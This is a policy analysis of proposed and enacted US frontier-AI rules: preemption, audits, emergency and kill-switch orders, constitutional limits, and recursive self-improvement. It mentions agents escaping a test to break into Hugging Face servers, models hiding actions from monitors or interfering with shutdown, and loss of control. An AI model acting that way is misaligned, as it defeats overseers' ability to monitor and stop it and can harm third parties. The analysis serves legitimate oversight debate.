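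He is right about that draft's priorities. But a law about pathogens doesn't have to protect teenagers from chatbots if another law can, just as aviation safety rules don't have to prevent car crashes. The only enacted bill on Steptoe's August list deals with intimate images, so Congress hasn't put catastrophic risk first in the laws it has passed.

The criticism is stronger when safety legislation removes other protections. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". She overstated the draft's effect, since it explicitly kept general laws and state power over released models. But the line between developing and releasing a model isn't always clear. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to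 encourage self-harm, a developer could argue the state was regulating development.

A state can also put both kinds of duty in one bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a public safety plan and, for chatbots that have a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, a child protection plan. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

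### Which state laws would survive

Under the FRONTIER Act, the distinction between consumer protection and safety regulation would determine which state laws are displaced. Trahan told Hendrix in June that the federal government should regulate "frontier model development, not products, not deployment, not use". Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The bill would leave in place general consumer law, protections for minors, and rules for companies that deploy or use AI.

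If Utah had passed HB 286, the bill would probably have displaced the public safety plan and left the child protection plan in force.

A state could argue that the word "new" in the clause protects duties already in force when Congress passes the bill, which would let California keep enforcing SB 53. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause, but courts give a statute's text more weight than a sponsor's summary.

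Trahan's November outline would change the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. The table shows how the three versions would apply to several state measures. The last column is provisional because she hasn't released the full text.

| State measure | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
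| Frontier safety duties, such as those in SB 53 | Displaced for three years | Displaced, unless "new" protects existing duties | Survive if more protective |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Displaced for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Child protection plans for chatbots | Probably survive | Survive | Probably survive |
| Colorado's notice rules for AI decisions | Probably survive | Probably survive | Probably survive |
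| Ordinary negligence suits | Survive | Survive | Probably survive |

The tech industry wants more uniformity than this. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained at a December 1 panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the online safety laws that the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave alone. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

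The Trump administration has focused on the laws that Trahan wants to keep. On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's general ban doesn't set detailed rules for AI, so it is hard to see which federal scheme a notice requirement would conflict with.

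A federal floor would create its own disputes over which law is more protective. For example, a state might require developers to report an escaped agent within 48 hours, but only if someone is injured. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours but require no injury. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal bill covers more escapes. Congress could avoid this problem by having the stricter law apply to each duty separately. A developer would then report escapes that injure someone within 48 hours and other escapes within 72.

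## What governments could do once a danger is found

A report that an agent has escaped, or that a model can help someone make a pathogen, is useful only if somebody can act on it. The weakest laws leave the response to the developer, and the strongest bills would let an official turn the model off. The table lists the main powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Where it appears | What it achieves |
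|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California SB 53 (law), FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its promises |
| Compliance audit | Illinois SB 315 (law, from 2028), FRONTIER Act | An auditor reports whether the developer followed its own framework |
| Licensed verification | FRONTIER Act | An independent verification organization (IVO) judges whether the framework is good enough |
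| Compulsory government testing | S. 2938 (bill) | Officials test the model themselves |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce suspends or restricts a model for a limited time |
| Shutdown order | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security has a model turned off after an incident |

Publication is a weak safeguard because a developer can describe a danger accurately and still release the model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the developer black out trade secrets and security details, although it would have to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

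### Following a plan and having a good one

If a developer commits in its framework to having one engineer watch every hacking test, an auditor would check whether the engineer was there each time, while an IVO would assess whether one engineer can watch a test that involves a thousand agents.

The U.S. House of Representatives text requires large developers to undergo the audit and very large ones to undergo both checks. Auditors would get unredacted records and access to staff, but the developer could make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

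An IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finding before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that was enough.

The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. It penalizes a developer that fails to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but not one that responds by rejecting them. The Under Secretary's rules would have to specify when corrections are mandatory, so the system's strength depends on rules that nobody has written. Trahan's November outline, which would let officials order corrections, seems intended to close this gap.

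The developer would also choose its IVO, and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to bonds that later failed. The problem could be worse for IVOs because few developers are large enough to need one, so losing a single client might ruin an IVO.

The bill relies mainly on licensing verifiers. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. A licensed verifier could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

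Victims of a catastrophe mostly couldn't sue the IVO. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury, so a hospital that lost only its records would have no claim. This leaves losing its license as the only serious penalty an IVO would face for careless work. Some protection is still reasonable, since no small organization could insure itself against a billion-dollar verdict.

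Verification would also start late. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the first IVO with room for clients got its license in July 2028, very large developers would have until July 2029 to hire one.

Illinois's audits are closer to the compliance audit than to verification. Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches, but neither became law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that applied. Certified developers would have gained some protection from injury lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the verifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act has no such register for its compliance auditors.

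The FRONTIER Act would probably displace Illinois's audits, though that depends on how the dispute over the word "new" is resolved. It would be less likely to displace the California bills, because it blocks only obligations on developers. SB 813's certificate was optional, and AB 1405's duties fell on auditors.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would consider the probability and size of both.

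Suppose a model gives its users $40 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. American agencies often value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they write safety rules, so the expected 1,000 deaths a year count as a loss of about $13 billion. The model would easily pass a cost-benefit test, although few people would knowingly accept a 1 percent annual chance of 100,000 deaths.

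The test also does not account for cheap improvements. A $50 million safeguard that halved that risk would prevent an expected $6.5 billion of harm, but the model already passes without it. And the definition does not compare a new model with its predecessor, which might provide nearly all of the same benefits at a tenth of the risk.

The IVO would do this weighing first, using methods that it proposed and the Under Secretary approved when granting the license. Two honest IVOs could disagree: if one estimated the chance of the attack at 1 percent and another at 4 percent, the second would calculate an expected loss of $52 billion and fail the model. A developer that knew this would hire the first. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check the result, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

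A cost-benefit test has an advantage over a ban on all catastrophic risk, which could prohibit every useful frontier model because each may carry some. Congress could keep the test but also set a maximum acceptable risk and require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents.

### The Energy Department's tests

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would have government employees do the testing. The Department of Energy would have to start its program within 90 days of enactment. A developer that refused to take part or to hand over what the department asked for could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine but no minimum.

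Where feasible, the program would arrange independent assessments and blind tests. But the department couldn't reject a model that tested badly.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill's penalties create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money. The lack of funding seems the more immediate problem, because a developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could release its model while testers were still working through a backlog. The department might then find a danger only after the public had access.

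The idea has some support beyond its sponsors. The table of contents of a larger AI proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office lists an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and the same obligation to participate.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the only part of the bill that lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that developing, deploying or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

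The finding must be in writing and give the facts and reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must apply them. Otherwise no assessment is required, which gives the Secretary less reason to develop methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.

In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary couldn't issue a second one based on the same facts.

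An order could restrict a model without stopping all use of it, for example by blocking one group of users or allowing internal use only under specified security measures. The order would have to describe any correction that could end the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. Unless it said otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by making a slightly different copy.

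The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the hearing officer would be the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose.

A final order could follow only while the provisional order was still in force. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days would need a new finding based on current facts. Once the final order was issued, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before that, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

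Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. That isn't much for a company earning $50 million a day from the model, but a court would also have to order compliance, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The section would also limit the president. Its procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration in a dispute with a company couldn't avoid the hearing by claiming such a risk.

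### A model that an IVO refers on day 0

If an IVO concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and that its model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. The table assumes that the Secretary acts the next day without advance notice, and that the developer uses all the time it has to request a hearing.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO refers the model, at most three days after reaching its conclusion |
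| 1 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer must comply (assumed date) |
| 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy of the order |
| 11 | The developer requests a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 41 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order (assumed date), two days before the provisional one would lapse |
| 45 | The developer sues (assumed date) |
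| 55 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The step from day 0 to day 1 is the least certain, because the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond to a referral. The IVO can't suspend the model on its own, so the developer could keep selling it if the Secretary did nothing.

If the Secretary was wrong, the developer would wait 43 days before a court could consider ordinary objections to the order. At $50 million a day, it would lose about $2.15 billion in sales and receive no compensation under section 8. The developer could shorten the wait by requesting a hearing on day 1, which would bring a decision by day 31. The provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it.

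The power to act before harm occurs requires this delay in court review. If a court could suspend an order on the day it was issued, it might do so before it understood the evidence, some of which could be classified. A reasonable compromise would let a judge review a provisional order after about two weeks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would therefore require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the act, told Computer Weekly that no current law guarantees that companies can do this.

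The bill defines the models it covers by the cost of training them instead of the number of computing operations used. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices, if the company offers them as a service and earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

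The department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". These include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Loss of control also counts. This bill defines it as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, while the FRONTIER Act leaves it undefined.

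| | FRONTIER Act emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No expiry date |
| Internal appeal | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days |
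| Court review | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for willful violations | None |

The Commerce Department might be able to act if a test showed that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, but Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring, Homeland Security could act at once, even if nobody was harmed. Commerce would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent before it could act in that case.

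The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because the Act excludes events during "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered somebody else's servers. Congress should settle this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to its emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section, so a developer facing a shutdown order after an incident could argue that the order was really about future risk and therefore came from the wrong department.

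Shutting down a widely used model can be dangerous. If hospitals relied on it to schedule surgery, a sudden shutdown could hurt patients. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. None of these would help much with a model whose weights are public, because the company can't turn off copies on thousands of other people's computers.

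### What companies have agreed to do

None of these federal powers is law, and for now the administration relies on cooperation. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

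Under Trump's AI executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gives officials no new power to delay a release if they find a danger during that period.

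The order does provide another way to respond, through a new clearinghouse of agencies and companies that is supposed to find software flaws and distribute fixes. If a model can break into hospital billing systems, fixing those systems reduces the risk without restricting the model, and it also protects against foreign models that an American order couldn't restrict. Neither the clearinghouse nor the order's test addresses biological dangers.

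The public can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also didn't provide for public transparency.

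The White House accord of September 29 gives companies more responsibility and the government less. Each of the six signatories agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The accord's external reviewers would check whether controls are "operating as intended", as in a compliance audit, but nobody has to judge whether the controls are adequate.

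*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It may still have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could argue that a company deceived customers if it advertised the accord's controls and never built them. The signatories also left room for legislation, acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

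### What the Constitution allows

A law that made developers get permission before releasing a model would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before anyone can hear it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. Courts sided with him because he was using the code to communicate ideas, but the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher both work for groups concerned about AI risk and favor restrictions,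 so their confidence that courts would uphold a licensing law deserves some caution.

A licensing system can be classified as an administrative prior restraint. Courts can accept one that sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify a refusal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders suspend models instead of licensing them, but they meet these criteria fairly well. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing and decide quickly. The weak points are the wait for a court and a definition of the risk that sets no minimum probability.

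The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because developers could not apply for a license until the new department had written its rules. Mark and Scher warn that outright moratoriums come close to classic prior restraints, which courts presume unconstitutional.

Critics can argue that any safety test restricts speech, since a chatbot's output is mostly text and a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen regulates content. Training a model to pass such a test could also change what it says about other subjects. If a court agreed that the test restricts speech, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

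Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think help with biological weapons fits that precedent much better than loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative. The break-ins of 2026 make loss of control less speculative, although they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

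Courts have also upheld limits on what software does without deciding whether the software is speech. For example, they have allowed restrictions on files that help people make untraceable guns. A rule about a model's ability to break into networks is easier to defend on this basis than a rule about what the model may say.

Mark and Scher expect courts to require a clear grant of authority from Congress for a licensing system, so a future president probably couldn't turn the voluntary tests into one by executive order.

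Restricting research would be harder. The US government might want to classify a training method that made dangerous models cheap to build, as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons research. But to stop a researcher from publishing, it would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

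The US government briefly succeeded in blocking publication in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Supporters of classifying AI research can cite that case, but the judge had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, and there is no comparable evidence for a training method. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A training method could spread even faster, and an American court couldn't stop a laboratory abroad from using it.

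## Capability escalation: what it means and how present texts treat it

Capability escalation is a rise in what AI systems can do beyond the level their safeguards were set for. An emergency order can stop a model that officials already know is dangerous, but a model that was safe to release in March may be able to do more by June, and its successor may be able to do still more. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define the term, although several of its clauses deal with parts of the problem.

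People use "capability escalation" to mean three different changes. A developer can build a new model that passes a capability threshold, a developer can upgrade a model that customers already have, or the pace of improvement can rise because AI does more of the research. A clause written for one of these changes can easily fail to cover the others.

### A new model passes a threshold

A developer's 2026 model might be able to find known software flaws but not exploit them, while its 2027 model could break into a well-defended network without help. OpenAI reported a jump of this kind when GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

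The FRONTIER Act handles new models better than it handles the other two changes. The U.S. House text requires a large developer's framework to cover every frontier model the developer has and to explain what would prompt an update.

However, the bill sets no deadline during training for a developer to run its tests. If a model passes the hacking threshold halfway through a six-month training run, the developer's public report on it is still not due until release. If the first customers use the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

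The bill does provide for tests going out of date. To get a license, an IVO would have to explain how its methods will "keep pace with" changes in frontier models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. The IVO would also decide how often to report, based partly on how the risks were changing. If a developer's models were getting better at hacking every month, the IVO could report monthly instead of every six months. These are some of the bill's best provisions on rising capability, but they cover only the very large developers that must hire an IVO.

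### A released model gains an ability

Suppose a company releases a model that can only write text. It can explain how to break into a network, but it can't run a program. The company later lets the model use a command line and browse the web. Its weights and training compute haven't changed, but now it can attempt the break-in itself.

The FRONTIER Act covers upgrades under the term "substantial modification," which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. A developer would have to publish a new report before or when deploying the modified model.

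The definition is somewhat circular. A change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, but a developer may need the assessment to find out how risky the change is. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria and could remove most of the circularity by listing some changes that always count, such as giving a model access to a command line.

A series of small changes is harder to catch. Suppose a company updates its model every month, and each update raises the model's success rate on a hacking test by 4 percentage points. After ten updates, the rate has risen from 20 to 60 percent. The company could argue that no single update was significant, and the definition doesn't mention the combined effect of several updates.

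Users can also make a model more capable without the developer's involvement. A user might write software that coordinates a thousand copies of it, or discover a prompt that gets past its refusals. The developer hasn't changed how it deploys the model, so it owes no new report, even if the model can now help with an attack that it couldn't before. This matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can retrain them. The developer may publish no further reports after the one that accompanies the release of the weights.

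The bill also uses "substantial modification" in a second way. The definition limits the term to a change in deployment, but the rule for counting a model's training compute treats it as a kind of further training, like fine-tuning. If a developer used reinforcement learning to double a released model's skill at biology, the extra compute would clearly count toward the total. Whether the retrained model needed a new report would depend on whether a court considered it a new model, a change in deployment or neither. Treating it as a new model seems the most sensible.

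The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on upgrades that only its own staff use.

As described in an early summary, the Sanders-Casar bill would avoid some of these problems. It would cover systems that are easy to modify and have an agency monitor them at every stage, so officials wouldn't need to identify which update made a model dangerous.

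### AI speeds up the research

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation makes the research for the next one 1.5 times as fast. The following generations would take 8 months, then about 5.3, then about 3.6. A four-month safety review would fit inside the first three periods, but in the fourth the developer would finish a new model before reviewers had finished with the previous one.

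Real progress would probably be less smooth, because better researchers, human or artificial, still have to wait for chips and for long experiments to finish. But a law with fixed deadlines would get weaker even if the pace rose only half this much.

The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act is its reporting rule for internal use. A large developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. These summaries would be due at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another reasonable schedule. Since developers do their research inside the company, officials would be more likely to learn about automated research from these summaries than from any public report.

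But the summaries are about catastrophic risk, and faster research isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. If AI agents did half of a developer's research and nothing had gone wrong, the developer could honestly report that it foresaw no catastrophe. It wouldn't have to mention that the share had been 10 percent at the time of the previous summary.

Few people would see the summaries, because the Under Secretary must restrict them to officials who need them, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress covers critical safety incidents, so members of Congress might not learn what the summaries contained. A well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue wouldn't count as a large developer, so it would send no summaries even if AI did all of its research.

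### Proposals on recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, has become a common subject of proposals since the summer. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned in a late-September paper that automated AI research could be imminent and called on the government to find out quickly what was happening.

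The table lists five American proposals. None of them had public bill text in the latest reports.

| Proposal | What it would do about recursive self-improvement | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Require disclosure and audits | An outline and news reports |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Ban it until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | A summary given to CNBC |
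| Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework | Require prompt reports when it is unsafe | A policy framework |
| Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's plan | Ban it permanently | A published campaign plan |
| California's recommendations | Let the state cap it, and require disclosure of the computing power involved | A published state report |

The FRONTIER Act rewrite would probably change current practice least. News reports of its disclosure and audit duties leave the most important details open. An auditor could check whether a developer had correctly reported how much research its agents did, or could judge whether that amount was safe, which is much harder.

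Khanna's bill would go further by also banning models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*. A new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. As of November 18, Khanna still only planned to introduce the bill, according to Crowell & Moring.

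Khanna told CNBC that he worries about both loss of control and misuse, Common Dreams reports. He also wants a treaty with China that would ban the same technology. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he says nobody has the capability yet and that "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it". A ban on a capability that doesn't exist burdens companies little at first. As they approach it, the burden depends on where the law draws the line.

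Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would rely on incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to promptly report unsafe recursive self-improvement, loss of control over agents, and failures of critical safeguards. The word "unsafe" poses the same problem as the FRONTIER Act's undefined "loss of control". A developer that considered its automated research safe would not have to report it, even if the research had doubled in speed.

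El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who won his Senate seat in November, offers the broadest plan. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), a page on his campaign website, describes recursive self-improvement as AI taking control of frontier research. The plan would ban it because it could produce superintelligence without anyone noticing. The plan also calls for independent scientists to certify safety before a pause on frontier AI ends, and for developers to report within 24 hours if a system escapes a test, gains unauthorized access or deceives its testers.

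California's recommendations may become law sooner than any of the federal proposals. The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Gov. Gavin Newsom announced its recommendations two days later. One would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature returns on December 7.

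California would have some institutions to build on. Newsom recently signed SB 813, on independent verification, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposed cap on the computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. Wiblin supports the plan and thinks California can act faster than Congress because it doesn't need to overcome a presidential veto. He also cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as next summer, much sooner than many experts expect.

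A company can count chips, so a cap on computing power would be fairly easy to apply. If a developer had 100,000 chips, a 10 percent cap would let its research agents use 10,000 of them. But if better software tripled the research each chip could do, those 10,000 chips could do work that used to take 30,000, without breaking the cap. The cap would go out of date in the same way as a training-compute threshold.

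### How fast capabilities are rising

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

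The difference between these rates matters for forecasting. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a regulator wants to know when models will manage tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of work. That requires about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 13 months if it doubles every four months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven months.

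The table compares these rates with the review periods in the FRONTIER Act. Each number is how many times longer the time horizon would be at the end of the period than at the start.

| Review | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary, every 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| IVO report, every 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Framework review, every year | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
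| Coverage threshold review, every 2 years | 11 | 64 | About 290 |

A model with a time horizon 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to score, while real research often has neither. A 50 percent success rate would also be very poor for an engineer working alone. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it measures the newest models least well. In March 2026, a correction to its method lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

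The rate also depends on the kind of work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give doubling times of seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity.

None of these doubling times shows that AI is causing the progress, because developers have also spent much more on chips and hired more researchers. A constant doubling time means rapid growth, but it doesn't mean that AI is accelerating its own development. Showing that would require evidence that doublings were getting quicker because of automated research.

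Most of the evidence on automated research comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an outside reviewer would want to know whether people reached the same figure. Other companies could define "leads" differently.

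Anthropic also reported, in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings are self-reported, but they are compatible. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the company would move only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude probably also helps with the rest, so the real effect could be larger.

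METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. This estimate is harder to reconcile with the system card. One possible explanation is that it concerned well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on other tasks. Another is that the faster rate hadn't lasted long enough for Anthropic to call it sustained. Either way, legislators couldn't reliably tell from these numbers how much AI is accelerating AI research.

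### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The proposals and their supporters use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) quotes a blueprint in which OpenAI described it as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". In a release printed by Random Lengths News, Newsom's office described it as a model designing "its own successor without human input". Khanna described it as "AI that can train itself". Recursive self-improvement has already begun by OpenAI's definition but doesn't exist by Khanna's.

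Anthropic's use of Claude for programming probably meets OpenAI's definition, since AI is speeding up AI development, but it doesn't meet the definition from Newsom's office, because people are still involved. *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time*, a 2026 Ya Libnan editorial, relays Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and says that people continued to direct and review the work. A reporting law could reasonably use OpenAI's broader definition, but a ban that used it would stop ordinary programming at most AI companies.

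The narrow definition is easy to avoid. If a law banned only self-improvement "without human input", a company could have an engineer click an approval button once a day. If agents propose 500 changes overnight and the engineer has an hour to review them, each change gets about seven seconds. The engineer is providing input, but it's hard to believe they are directing the research. A useful definition would have to consider whether people can understand and refuse what the agents propose.

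An automated tuning script needs even less human attention. Engineers have long used simple programs that run unattended overnight, try hundreds of training settings, and keep the ones that produce the best model. This isn't recursive self-improvement, because the better model doesn't make the script better at choosing settings, and the next search will be no faster.

The answer changes if the model itself chooses which settings to try, because a better model might then make better choices and so produce an even better model. This feedback from one generation to the next matters more than whether a person was present.

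Developers also commonly train one model on another's output. For example, a company might train a smaller, cheaper model on ten million worked math solutions written by a large one. The large model supplies the training material, but people choose the task, and the smaller model will usually remain weaker than the large one. This isn't recursive self-improvement in any worrying sense, though it can spread a dangerous ability to a cheaper model.

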